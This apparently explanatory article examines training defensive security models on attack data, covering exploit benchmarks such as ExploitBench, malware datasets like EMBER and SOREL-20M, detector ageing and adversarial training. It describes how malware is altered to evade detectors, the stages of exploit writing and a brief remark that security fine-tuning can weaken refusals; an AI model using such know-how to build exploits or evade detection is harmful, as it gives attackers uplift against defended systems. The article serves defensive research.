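# Training defensive security models on attack data: defensive gain and offensive uplift

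## What attack data is and how a defensive model learns from it

A detection model judges whether a file, script or event is malicious. A response model proposes or takes actions to contain an attack and recover from it. Developers train both on examples that must include attack data: malware, exploit code (code that uses a software flaw to get a result an attacker wants), logs of rehearsed break-ins and records of real ones.

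Some models that learn from attack data could also help an attacker. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang et al., 2026) surveys security work by AI agents, which are language models that run commands and use other software. It concludes that more capable agents identify threats more accurately and also do more damage when used in attacks. The question for any training run is therefore whether it could help defenders more than attackers.

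### Kinds of attack data

A malware sample is a harmful program that researchers keep for study. The usual harmless substitute is a 68-byte file from EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006). EICAR, a European antivirus research institute, developed it with another researchers' organisation so that people could test their antivirus software without a real virus. The file contains no viral code and only prints a line of text when it runs, yet most scanners treat it as an infection. Worry about who holds attack data is much older than language models, and EICAR also advises researchers to politely decline when strangers ask for real samples.

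Exploit code is harder to illustrate safely, because code that works against real software is useful to anyone who has it. The closest safe examples come from practice puzzles. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, competitors break into a deliberately vulnerable program to recover a hidden string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a test built from such puzzles, includes a solution script for each one to prove it can be solved. These scripts have the form of exploit code, but they target only the puzzles.

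A red team attacks an organisation at its request, to find weaknesses before real intruders do, and red-team logs record what the team typed and the events that followed on the machines. One entry might be the command `whoami`, which prints the name of the current user. *System User Discovery With Whoami*, a detection rule from the log-analysis software maker Splunk, flags the command because red teams and intruders both use it to learn which account they have got into. Administrators also type it while troubleshooting, and the rule lists them as a known source of false alarms. A detector therefore needs the surrounding events, and test data that include them. Splunk's *Whoami Priv* is a log of the command from a simulated attack, and *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* combines an automated red team with simulated staff who exchange emails and open files on a schedule.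 Mohr, Shaffer and colleagues, at the US Naval Postgraduate School, call the shortage of labelled real-world logs a severe constraint on machine learning for red-team analysis, and they tested synthetic logs as a substitute. An attack trace is a step-by-step record of each command, the tool's output and the log lines it left. AI agents doing security work also produce these traces, and at least one large corpus of them exists.

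Intrusion records document real attacks rather than scripted ones. The security company WitFoo has published 114 million events from the networks of five organisations, recorded in July and August 2024. One row might record an employee's ordinary logon, with the time and stand-ins for the real username and network addresses. Only 0.11% of the events are labelled "malicious". In SecurityBrief New Zealand's *WitFoo opens 100 million-record cyber attack dataset* (2026), the company's chairman, Charles Herring, argued that most public datasets come from laboratories with scripted attacks and don't teach a model what real intruders look like. His point about realism is fair, but WitFoo's labels can be wrong. An event is labelled malicious if it belongs to a confirmed incident, and benign if it belongs to none and matches none of WitFoo's 261 detection rules. An intrusion that WitFoo's software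 missed would therefore be labelled benign, and a model trained on those labels could learn to miss it too.

### Labels, text and actions

A classifier takes a file or an event and outputs a label, sometimes with a score. A generative model outputs text or actions. *DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks of both types in one set of security tests. In one task, the model reads a web page and labels it "malicious" or "legitimate". In another, it receives a function with a known flaw and writes a corrected version. In a third, it plays the attacker in a simulated network and chooses up to 100 actions to take over the machines.

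An attacker who obtained a malware classifier could use it to test their own files but could not get malware out of it, whereas they might with a generative model. This risk depends on the model rather than the task it is used for. The systems in *DefenderBench* that answer with a single word are general language models, and they can still write code when prompted.

Generative models can also repeat what they were trained on. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as the encoding of specific training sequences in a model's weights, so that the model assigns them very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output such a sequence. The common test is to give the model the first 50 tokens (word fragments) of a 100-token training passage and check whether it continues with the other 50. Models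 memorise only some of their training data.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows that a match between a model's output and a text is little proof that the model memorized the text. With one published method, a model reproduced a famous line by a hockey player, but it also reproduced a basketball player's remark from the 2026 NBA Finals, which took place long after the model's training ended. A fair test has to compare training text with similar text that the model never saw. A claim that a security model has leaked an exploit from its training set would need the same comparison.

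### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. The usual form is supervised fine-tuning, in which the dataset pairs prompts with expert answers, as *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower −log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*), which makes the example answer more probable. A defender might pair a log excerpt with an analyst's written verdict. Because the model learns to produce the answers, attack text in an answer trains it to write such text, while attack text in a prompt trains it to respond to such text.

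In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and training rewards the successful ones. For example, the model might write patches for a flawed program and get a reward whenever the crash disappears and the program still works. Nobody has to write the right answer in advance, but some of the model's attempts have to succeed. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning often stalls on harder problems without first training on strong demonstrations. The reward also determines which skill the model learns, so the same flawed program could be used to train patching or attacking.

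Researchers disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning generalises better. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared them on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, and found that supervised fine-tuning tended to memorise its examples while reinforcement learning carried over to new rules and new scenes. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reports that plain fine-tuning does as well or better when the training data are suitable, and *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the experiments behind the original contrast varied widely in their conditions. The difference between memorising and generalising matters for attack data because a model that generalises can deal with flaws it has never seen, which makes it more useful to both defenders and attackers than a model that has memorised old exploits, many of which have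 already been patched against.

Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text it learned in earlier training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes models that, after fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels, produced long verbatim passages from books by other authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels had a comparable effect, while synthetic stories had very little. The passages came from earlier training and not from the fine-tuning data, a distinction that *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) emphasizes. These experiments concern books and news articles. If exploit code behaves the same way, a developer who fine-tunes a general model on harmless security text can't assume that the model won't reproduce exploit code from its earlier training.

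### Reading an attack and writing one

Defenders mostly want a model that understands attacks, and often don't need it to write them. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could learn to understand toxic language without learning to generate it. The researchers mixed about 212 million tokens of text from toxic Reddit documents into the last four billion tokens of training for OLMo 1B, a small open language model. Ordinary training penalises the model for every token it fails to predict, including toxic ones, and so teaches it to produce them. Wang and colleagues removed the penalty for toxic tokens but kept those tokens in the context, so the model still had to use them to predict the harmless text that followed.

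The original model, which had little exposure to toxic text, produced the least of it and was also the worst at recognising it. Ordinary training on the Reddit text made the model's output markedly more toxic. The altered training improved recognition more than ordinary training did, without the rise in toxic output. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so exposure to toxic text seems to have been necessary.

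It is unclear how far this carries over to attack data. Recognising an insult is easy to separate from uttering one, but someone who fully understands an exploit is a good part of the way to writing it. A second experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests a similar problem. Models trained on documents about invented entities learned to answer questions about them accurately while avoiding their names. The models still conveyed what they knew about the entities, and with an exploit, that knowledge may be what one would want to hold back.

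### Defensive gain and offensive uplift

Defensive gain is how much a training step improves a model's performance on defenders' tasks, measured as its score after the step minus its score before. *Primus*, by Yu, Chiang and colleagues, reports that further training on their collection of security text raised the aggregate score on public security benchmarks by 15.9%.

Offensive uplift is the added ability to carry out attacks that a model gives someone, compared with what they could do using the tools already available to them. Because the baseline is the attacker without the model, a rise in the model's own attack score does not by itself establish uplift. In a hypothetical test of 100 attack tasks, suppose a model solves 30 before a training step and 45 after it. Those scores do not show how many of the tasks an attacker could already complete without the model.

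| Tasks attackers can already solve | Uplift from the model before training | Uplift after training | Uplift the training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| 35 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The training is the same in every row, but it adds a good deal to what attackers can do if they have only weak tools and nothing if they already have something better. The calculations assume that everyone solves the tasks in the same order, easiest first, so an attacker with 60 successes can already do everything the model can. In practice, the sets of tasks that different tools can solve overlap less neatly. A model that solves nothing new can also help attackers by being cheaper or easier to use. The same model can give a novice and an experienced criminal group different amounts of uplift, because the novice can solve fewer of the tasks to begin with. Defensive gain and offensive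 uplift also have no common unit, so twenty more points on a malware-detection test can't be compared directly with ten more successful attacks.

### One flaw, from analysis to patch

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent handled a single flaw in GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program. A malformed image could make the program access memory beyond what it had set aside. The agent first analyzed the code, finding the part that reads the image format and tracing how data reach it. It then built a proof of concept, an input that shows the flaw is real. This was a small malformed image, and the agent used a checking tool compiled into the program to confirm that it caused a crash. Finally, the agent wrote a patch and revised it until the image no longer caused a crash and the project's own tests still passed.

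An attacker would leave this path after the crash and write an exploit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes that work as a series of steps, in which the attacker turns an uncontrolled crash into controlled access to memory, gets past the program's protections and finally makes the program run code of their choosing. Each step takes different skills. When Lee and Brumley gave eight public models known flaws in a browser engine, the models routinely triggered crashes, but only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got as far as running its own code, and only on one flaw. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public, did so on 18 of 41 flaws.

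Defenders can often write a patch without an exploit, but *ExploitGym* (2026), another test of exploit writing, lists several uses they have for one: judging how severe a flaw is, deciding what to patch first and checking that a protection works.

Finding a flaw was harder than patching it in Shi and colleagues' tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 produced a valid patch in 82.3% of cases when it received the proof of concept and the crash report, and in 19.2% when it had to find a flaw itself. For OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4, tested on an enlarged set of flaws, the figures were 87.1% and 65.9%. Some of the patches only blocked the crash where it appeared and left the underlying defect in place. Still, finding flaws is probably where defense and offense overlap, because whoever is better at it can go on to write either the patch or the exploit.

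Three benchmarks cover different stretches of this sequence:

- **Cybench**: Zhang and colleagues give an agent 40 professional-level CTF puzzles, each of which it solves by recovering the flag. They rate difficulty by how long the first human team took, which ranges from two minutes to almost 25 hours.
- **CyberGym**: Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, give an agent a description of a known flaw and the unpatched code, and ask for a proof of concept, across 1,507 flaws in 188 projects. An attempt succeeds if it crashes the unpatched version and does not crash the patched one.
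- **ExploitBench**: Lee and Brumley give an agent one of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, together with the patch. They score how far it climbs through 16 graded steps in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own.

A higher score on any of these tests is evidence of ability, but it shows uplift only when compared with a measure of what attackers could do without the model. That baseline changes quickly, as the jump from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.4 suggests.

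### Skills that serve both sides

The overlap extends well beyond software flaws. Most of what an attacker needs to be good at has a close counterpart in defence.

| Attacker's skill | Defender's counterpart |
|---|---|
| Gathering information about a target | Monitoring threats and keeping track of one's own systems |
| Writing malware and attack tools | Writing and automating security tools |
| Running tools to reach an attack's intermediate goals | Running security tools and controls day to day |
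| Staying hidden during and after an attack | Detecting, investigating and responding to attacks |
| Getting in, through software flaws or by deceiving people | Writing safer software and closing off ways in |

The overlap between attack and defense varies by row. In the last row, both sides can want the same output, since a working proof of concept is as useful to the person fixing the flaw as to the person exploiting it. Restricting what the model may write would hinder defenders too, which is one reason some propose "differential access", under which trusted defenders get such abilities on better terms than everyone else. Hiding and detecting an attack overlap less. Both depend on knowing what traces an attack leaves, but a detection model can use that knowledge while producing only alerts.

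## Public malware datasets: EMBER and SOREL-20M

Researchers have trained classifiers on real malware since at least 2001. For most of that time, each group used its own private collection, which made classifiers hard to compare. A public dataset solves that problem, but its publisher has to decide how much malware to release.

### From a file to a verdict

Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, describe a classifier that labels Windows programs as malicious or benign without running them. Software first converts each program into 2,351 numbers that describe features such as its size, the Windows functions it calls, the number of web addresses in it and how often each possible byte value occurs. Anderson and Roth labeled the training files using VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. They labeled a file malicious if more than 40 products flagged it and benign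 if none did. Files flagged by 1 to 40 products received neither label. These files are harder to classify, and Anderson and Roth call their dataset relatively easy.

The decision rule consists of 100 decision trees. Each tree puts a file through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features and ends in a number. Training adds the trees one at a time and fits each new one to the errors that the earlier ones leave. For a file with features *x*, the score is

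*s*(*x*) = σ(*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + … + *f*<sub>100</sub>(*x*))

where *f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) is the output of tree *k* and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The classifier flags the file if *s*(*x*) is at least some threshold *t*.

The choice of *t* depends on how many false alarms the user will accept. The detection rate is the share of malicious files that the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign files that it flags. Lowering *t* raises both. With *t* at 0.871, Anderson and Roth's classifier detected 92.99% of the malware in their test set with a false-alarm rate under 0.1%. When they allowed a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 98.2%.

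The higher detection rate would usually be worse in practice because it comes with many more false alarms. Suppose a company scans a million files, of which 100 are malicious. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier catches about 98 of the 100 but also flags about 10,000 harmless files. At 0.1%, it catches about 93 and flags about 1,000 harmless files. A detection rate therefore means little without its false-alarm rate.

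This model is tiny by current standards, with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, and it took three hours to train. Anderson and Roth compared it with MalConv, a neural network with about a million parameters that reads a program's raw bytes. MalConv took ten days to train on two graphics processors and detected slightly less malware, 92.2% at a 0.1% false positive rate. Features alone were therefore enough to train a good detector, so a dataset may not need to include the programs themselves.

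### What the makers released and withheld

Three larger or newer datasets followed EMBER and used its feature format or an updated version of it. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) was built by the security company Sophos with ReversingLabs. *BODMAS* (Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues) added more recent malware, sorted into 581 families of related programs. The current successor, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), comes from a team that includes both of EMBER's creators. All four datasets provide features and labels but differ in what else they offer.

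| Dataset | Files described | Period of the malware | Malware files | Benign files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 1.1 million | 2017 or earlier | Withheld | Withheld |
| SOREL-20M | 19.7 million | January 2017 to April 2019 | 9.9 million, disabled | Withheld |
| BODMAS | 134,435 | August 2019 to September 2020 | 57,293 | Withheld |
| EMBER2024 | 3.2 million | September 2023 to December 2024 | Withheld | Withheld |

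None of the four releases includes the harmless programs themselves. They are mostly other people's copyrighted software, and copyright seems to have restricted the releases more consistently than fear of attackers did.

Anderson and Roth gave three reasons why malware datasets are hard to publish. Copyright protects many benign programs, and VirusTotal forbids customers from sharing what they download. Labelling takes expert time, and the antivirus verdicts that could replace it may be proprietary. Finally, a large dataset of working malware might reach people who don't know how to handle it safely. Publishing features instead of the programs themselves avoids these problems. For example, a count of how often each byte occurs doesn't record the order of the bytes, so nobody can rebuild the program from it.

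But Anderson and Roth also published each file's hash, a fingerprint that identifies the original, so that researchers with access to the files could match them to the features. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) retrieved 399,992 of EMBER's 400,000 labelled malicious files from VirusTotal. The features-only release therefore left VirusTotal, which charges for access on that scale, to decide who gets the malware. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues write that they cannot release the original files, but they supply code that downloads them for anyone with a VirusTotal access key.

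Harang and Rudd thought that EMBER was too small, since commercial classifiers train on tens or hundreds of millions of files. Its 200,000 test files were too few to reliably measure false-alarm rates of one in a thousand or lower, and its baseline classifier already scored close to the maximum. Above all, they thought it was too restrictive, because researchers who had only the features could not invent better ones. SOREL-20M therefore includes the malware itself, disabled so that it will not run. Sophos AI, the research group at Sophos, lists the whole dataset in Amazon's registry of open data. BODMAS also includes the original file of each malware sample.

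### Would ten million malware files help attackers?

*Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020), Sophos AI's post announcing the release, argued that the files would be much more useful to defenders than to attackers. Getting a disabled sample to run again would take knowledge, skill and time, and attackers have easier and cheaper ways to obtain malware. The samples were also old, so the team expected antivirus products to recognise the vast majority of them and most of the servers they were built to contact to be offline. Defenders would get a common benchmark of realistic size, which the team hoped would do for malware detection what the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures had done for image recognition.

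The post's most persuasive argument is that attackers have cheaper sources, because uplift depends on what attackers can already get. VirusShare, a public malware archive, held 41.7 million files when Joyce and colleagues described it, about four times as many malware files as SOREL-20M. Labels for most of them are also online, so an attacker would not have needed Sophos to sort them. The post also claims a consensus in the security industry that releasing attack tools makes everyone safer. It offers no evidence for that consensus, and a tool that defenders use to test their own networks differs from an archive of criminal software.

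Sophos AI conceded that a skilled attacker might learn techniques from the samples or build attack tools from them. Disabling the files does little to prevent this, since it mainly stops accidents and novices. But a ready-made malware collection would help novices most, and the skilled attackers who could get past the safeguard are the most likely to have other sources.

The benefit may also have been smaller than Sophos AI hoped. *Binary-30K* (2025) points out that most studies using SOREL-20M work from its features rather than the malware files. One likely reason is that the dataset doesn't include the benign files. Researchers who invent a new feature can compute it for the malware but not for the harmless programs, and a classifier has to train on both. Harang and Rudd acknowledged that the missing files would hinder direct comparisons. If most of the research used only the features,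 most of the defensive gain would have been available without releasing any malware.

Features also have offensive uses. Joyce and colleagues sorted a sample of papers that cite EMBER, with help from the language model GPT-4o, and classed 36.2% as defensive machine-learning security and 18.1% as offensive work such as evading classifiers. The offensive work isn't misuse, since Anderson and Roth had listed research on attacks among the dataset's purposes, and defenders need it for adversarial training, which teaches a detector to catch samples altered to evade it. Still, withholding the malware files doesn't guarantee that a dataset serves only defence.

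Joyce and colleagues describe how people have used EMBER in research, teaching and competitions, and mention no real attack that relied on it. Studies that use SOREL-20M, such as *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026), also report no misuse. This is weak evidence that the datasets have not been misused, because none of these researchers set out to look for it and an attacker who learned a technique from a sample would leave little sign of where it came from.

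### How classifiers age

Malware changes as attackers write new programs and revise old ones, so classifiers trained on earlier samples get worse at detecting it. Researchers call this concept drift. To measure it, they have to train on earlier files and test on later ones. A random split puts some later malware in the training set, which makes a classifier look better than it would be in use. *TESSERACT* (2024) aims to remove this kind of bias.

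Yang and colleagues took classifiers trained on EMBER and SOREL-20M and tested them month by month on the newer files in BODMAS. They measured F1, which combines missed malware and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of malicious files caught, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of malicious files missed. A perfect classifier scores 100%.

| Classifier | On its own dataset | October 2019 | February 2020 | June 2020 | September 2020 |
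|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, EMBER | 98.62% | 94.87% | 93.43% | 97.76% | 92.14% |
| Decision trees, SOREL-20M | 98.79% | 97.67% | 95.73% | 98.94% | 95.70% |
| Neural network, SOREL-20M | 98.01% | 94.79% | 93.23% | 96.74% | 82.88% |

The decline is uneven. In June 2020 the decision trees trained on SOREL-20M did slightly better than on SOREL-20M itself, and then all three classifiers dropped over the summer. The SOREL-20M trees held up better than the EMBER ones, but the comparison can't show whether that is because SOREL-20M is about ten times larger or because its malware is more recent. False-alarm rates can also rise. Yang and colleagues set each classifier to a 0.1% false-alarm rate, but the SOREL-20M trees reached 4.82% in February 2020, enough to make them unusable in many offices.

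In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) examined which malware a classifier misses as it ages. They trained decision trees on the first month of BODMAS and tested them on the next twelve months, during which F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91. Part of the decline came from malware families that were not in the training data. The classifier missed half of the malware from these families in the first test month, when they made up only 3.4% of that month's malware, but by the last month they made up 15%. Families in the training data also changed, and the share of their malware that the classifier missed rose from 3.64% to 15.32%.

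Saul and colleagues recovered much of the loss by retraining the classifier every month with 1% of the previous month's files, correctly labelled. Judging by the size of their dataset, that is only about 66 new files a month. Average detection rose from 93.6% to 95.8%, and false alarms fell slightly. This is good evidence that recent attack data improves defence, and it suggests that a small, steady supply can help considerably even when a team already has a large archive.

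Other results show larger drops in performance, which age only partly explains. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 detectors on EMBER's 2017 files and tested them on programs dated from 2019 to 2022. The best detector, which used the same type of decision trees as EMBER's own model, fell from an F1 score of 0.99 to an average of 0.78, and MalConv fell from 0.99 to 0.52. However, the newer files came from a different collector, and the leading models' scores rose and fell from one period to the next, whereas ageing alone should have produced a steadier decline.

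Vieira and colleagues' results show the same difficulty more clearly. Their classifier, trained on EMBER and BODMAS, detected 97.50% of malware in its own test set at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only 35.46% in SOREL-20M. Newer files can't explain the drop, because SOREL-20M's malware is older than that in BODMAS. The classifier also detected 96.28% of a smaller collection of malware from 2022, so a dataset's source can evidently matter more than its age. *AsmRAG* (2026) gives a cleaner measurement of ageing, within a single dataset. The F1 of an EMBER-type model fell from 0.948 on files from mid-2023 to 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024.

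EMBER2024 was designed with this problem in mind. Joyce and colleagues gathered the same number of files every week for 64 weeks, trained a classifier on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12. The classifier detected 94.48% of the malware at a 1% false-alarm rate, so a gap of up to three months did little harm. They also set aside 6,315 malicious files that none of VirusTotal's roughly 70 antivirus products had detected at first, and tested the classifier on these evasive files mixed with 303,000 benign ones. Its precision-recall score, which is 1 when every malicious file ranks above every benign one, was 0.57, compared with 0.90 for malware from new families tested against the same benign files. The evasive files date from the same 64 weeks as the rest of the dataset, so newer training data alone would not have solved the problem.

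### What carries over to generative models

The reasons for using recent data and testing at a fixed false-alarm rate apply to any model that has to recognise current attacks. Saul and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro reports of what programs had done in a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspicious files. The model identified 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the benign programs, far too many for practical use.

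Saul and colleagues got better results by having Gemini write detection rules. It wrote 13,998 rules from 4,307 malware reports, and they kept the 8,648 that passed their checks, which included raising no alarm on about 7,000 benign programs. Combining these rules with Gemini's own verdicts and the ordinary decision trees kept F1 at 0.975 a year later without retraining. Gemini's training data might have included the 2019 and 2020 samples, so they repeated the rule-writing with malware first seen in 2026. The new rules caught 93.9% of the test samples, compared with 94.2% for the original rules. They needed malware reports for this method, but did not have to train Gemini on them.

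The safeguards carry over less well to language models. Releasing only features works for classifiers because they need nothing else. Byte counts could not teach a language model to write malware, explain an intrusion or repair a program. Training it for the two defensive tasks requires readable code, commands and logs, which are also informative to attackers.

Disabling a sample stops it from running, but a language model doesn't run the samples it trains on, so a disabled sample could teach it about as much as a working one if the code is still readable. The age of the samples is also less reassuring, because old files are hard to reuse once their servers are offline and antivirus products recognise them, but their techniques may still work. Saul and colleagues suggest that core techniques change more slowly than the surface features of files, which would explain why rules written from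 September 2019 malware remained effective for a year. Old malware could therefore stay useful for training a generative model long after it has lost its value for training a classifier, and whoever uses the model would benefit.

Sophos AI's point that attackers have cheaper sources holds for the malware files, but not for a model that has learned from them and explains techniques on request. Such a model is easier for novices to use than an archive of ten million programs, so it would still help novices who already have access to VirusShare.

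## Training malware detectors on samples built to evade them

EMBER2024's classifier did poorly on evasive malware even though its training files were recent. Adversarial training addresses evasion more directly. The defender alters known malware until the detector misses it, then trains the detector on the altered version, labeled as malicious. This method requires the defender to produce attack data rather than only collect it, as was done for EMBER and its successors.

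### The objective

Ordinary training lowers a detector's error on the files in its training set. Adversarial training also lowers its error on the worst altered version of each file. Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), combine the two goals in one objective:

min<sub>θ</sub> Σ<sub>(x, y)</sub> [ λ · max<sub>x′ ∈ P(x)</sub> *L*(*f*(*x*′, θ), *y*) + (1 − λ) · *L*(*f*(*x*, θ), *y*) ]

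Here *x* is a file and *y* is its correct label, malicious or benign. The detector *f* has adjustable parameters θ, and *f*(*x*, θ) is its output for the file. The loss *L* grows as the output gets further from the correct label. *P*(*x*) is the set of altered versions of *x* that still do what *x* does, and *x*′ is one of those versions. The sum Σ runs over the training set, and λ, a number between 0 and 1 (commonly 0.5), determines how much the altered files count.

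The attacker solves the "max" by finding the altered version that the detector gets most wrong, and the defender solves the "min" by adjusting θ so that even this version gets the right label. Suppose a detector gives a malicious file a 90% probability of being malicious but gives the worst altered version only 10%. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, the original file has a loss of 0.11 and the altered one 2.30. With λ at 0.5, the total is 1.20, nearly all of it from the altered file, so training mostly corrects that error. The improved detector has different weak points, so the worst altered version changes and the process repeats.

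Early work on adversarial training used images. For an image, *P*(*x*) can be every picture whose pixels differ from the original's by less than some small amount, because a person would still see the same thing. Pixel values also vary smoothly, so calculus can be used to find which way to change them. Programs have neither property. Changing one byte without regard to the others will probably break the program, and a broken program is no threat. *P*(*x*) therefore has to consist of versions of the program that behave the same way, and these can differ greatly from the original. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that most methods with guaranteed robustness assume small changes.

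Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, because there is no complete list of behaviour-preserving changes. In practice, the defender runs a particular attack program and trains on the best version it finds. The detector learns to resist that program, and only testing can show whether it also resists others.

### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Making altered files that still run used to be too slow for large-scale training. Lucas and colleagues used three published attacks, the slowest of which took about 74 minutes per file on average. At that rate, a single pass through their training data would have taken about 31 years if they had altered the files one at a time. They sped up the attacks, stopped each one after a few rounds and divided the work among more than 140 processes on 13 servers. A pass then took between one and ten days.

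The experiments started from a version of MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes, and used a collection of 278,316 Windows programs. The main test ran each attack on 100 malicious programs that had not been used to train the network. The attacks ran for up to 200 rounds and could use full knowledge of the network. An altered program counted as detected if its score stayed above the threshold that gives a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

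| Network | Detects attack A | Detects attack B | Detects attack C | Detects unaltered malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 10% | 74% | 16% | 96% |
| Trained only on the attack in question | 95% | 94% | 70% | About 95% for A and B, 90% for C |
| Trained on all three | 86% | 87% | 79% | 91% |

Training on an attack gave good protection against it but lowered detection of ordinary malware by one to six percentage points. Detection can fall much further if the defender chooses the samples badly. When Lucas and colleagues included more heavily altered versions of attack C, detection of ordinary malware fell to 17%.

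Training on all three attacks also gave the network some protection against a set of changes that was not in its training. It detected 49% of the programs altered with those changes, compared with 23% for the original network.

Training on randomly altered files raised detection of attack A only from 10% to 22%, whereas training on files that the attack had altered to fool the network raised it to 87%. A detector evidently improves little when trained on samples that are easy for it to classify, which makes it harder to separate the defensive use of an attack program from its offensive use.

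Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors to find out when the method works. They point out that a high detection rate after training proves little if the detector already resisted the attack, so they subtract the earlier rate. They also compare the gain with the room there was for improvement:

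relative gain = (*R*<sub>h</sub> − *R*<sub>v</sub>) / (100 − *R*<sub>v</sub>)

*R*<sub>h</sub> is the percentage of altered malware that the hardened (adversarially trained) detector catches, and *R*<sub>v</sub> is the percentage that the ordinary detector catches under the same attack. For the results of Lucas and colleagues, the formula gives 94% for attack A, 77% for attack B and 64% for attack C. Attack B had the smallest gain in percentage points, but only because the ordinary detector already caught most of its samples.

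Bostani and colleagues used two realistic attacks, one with full knowledge of the detector and one with none. Training a deep neural network on the full-knowledge attack raised its detection of that attack's samples by 63.6 percentage points, but raised its detection of the zero-knowledge attack's samples by only 0.3 points. That network used a large set of features, most of which are absent from any given app. In a network with a more compact set, training on the zero-knowledge attack raised detection of that attack's samples by 84.8 points and of the full-knowledge attack's samples by 86.0. Bostani and colleagues conclude that training protects against a new attack when the training samples alter the same features as that attack. This explains the results well, but defenders will find it hard to use in advance because they don't know which features the next attacker will alter.

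The loss of performance on ordinary files depended heavily on the type of detector. The first of these deep networks kept an F1 score of about 89% after training on realistic samples. A simple linear detector, which adds up a fixed weight for each feature, fell from 86.1% to 72.6% in one setting. Because it has only one weight per feature, correcting for evasive samples also changes how it classifies everything else.

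### Training the attacker too

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent results on hardening. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attack program that chooses from a fixed list of changes that preserve an Android app's behaviour. The program earns a reward when the altered app gets closer to passing as harmless. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers trained a new attacker against the detector, collected every evasive sample it found during training, and retrained the detector with those samples added.

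One study tested seven types of detector against attackers with full access to the detector's scores. The detectors initially caught about 0.1% of the learned attacker's samples over a three-year test. After training on such samples, they caught 90.1% from a newly trained attacker and 83.7% from an older attack not used in their training. Training on the older attack worked much less well. Those detectors caught 37.6% of the learned attacker's samples and 64.4% of the older attack's own. The older attack always makes the changes that look best at each step, so it keeps producing similar samples. The learned attacker tries many combinations while it trains, so the detector sees more of what an attacker could do.

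Hardening lowered the detectors' average F1 score in the first month of testing from 80.4% to 74.8%. One linear detector fell from 78.7% to 60.8%, but a deep network lost nothing. Ageing lowered scores far more than hardening did, with the ordinary detectors averaging only 26.7% over three years. The hardened ones averaged 29.5%, so the extra variety in their training data may have helped a little with new malware.

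The protection depended almost entirely on which changes the attacker could make. McFadden and colleagues repeated the hardening with only half of the list of changes. The detectors caught 91.3% of the samples from an attacker restricted to the same half, but only 8.7% once the attacker could use the full list. Lucas and colleagues found a much higher rate, 49%, for unfamiliar changes. One likely reason for the gap is that McFadden's attacker trained directly against the hardened detector and could find whichever new changes worked best. Real attackers rarely have such access, so the test is severe, but it shows that a high score against known changes is weak evidence of protection against new ones.

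Detectors therefore need regular updates that include evasive samples. When McFadden and colleagues retrained hardened detectors every month on ordinary new files, the three-year average F1 rose to 47.9%, but detection of the learned attacker's samples fell from 99.9% to 80.6%. Adding a round of hardening to each monthly update gave an F1 of 49.0% and kept detection at 99.4%. The attacker in this test did all its learning at the start, so the 90.1% detection rate against a newly trained attacker is a better guide to how the detectors would do against someone who keeps trying.

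Another approach is to build resistance into the detector's structure. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proposes a detector that first transforms a file's features and then computes a score that can only rise as the transformed values increase, so an attacker can't lower the score by raising those values. This approach still needs attack data, because the transformation has to reflect what attackers can change, and the system learns that from examples of attacks. The experiments also showed a trade-off between robustness and ordinary detection.

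### Foundation-Sec and the altered scripts

Security fine-tuning can weaken a language model's refusals, and it may also make the model easier to evade. Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a language model for security work, by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further on security text and then training it to follow instructions. Cisco says this training covered general security knowledge and did not specifically teach the model to classify scripts.

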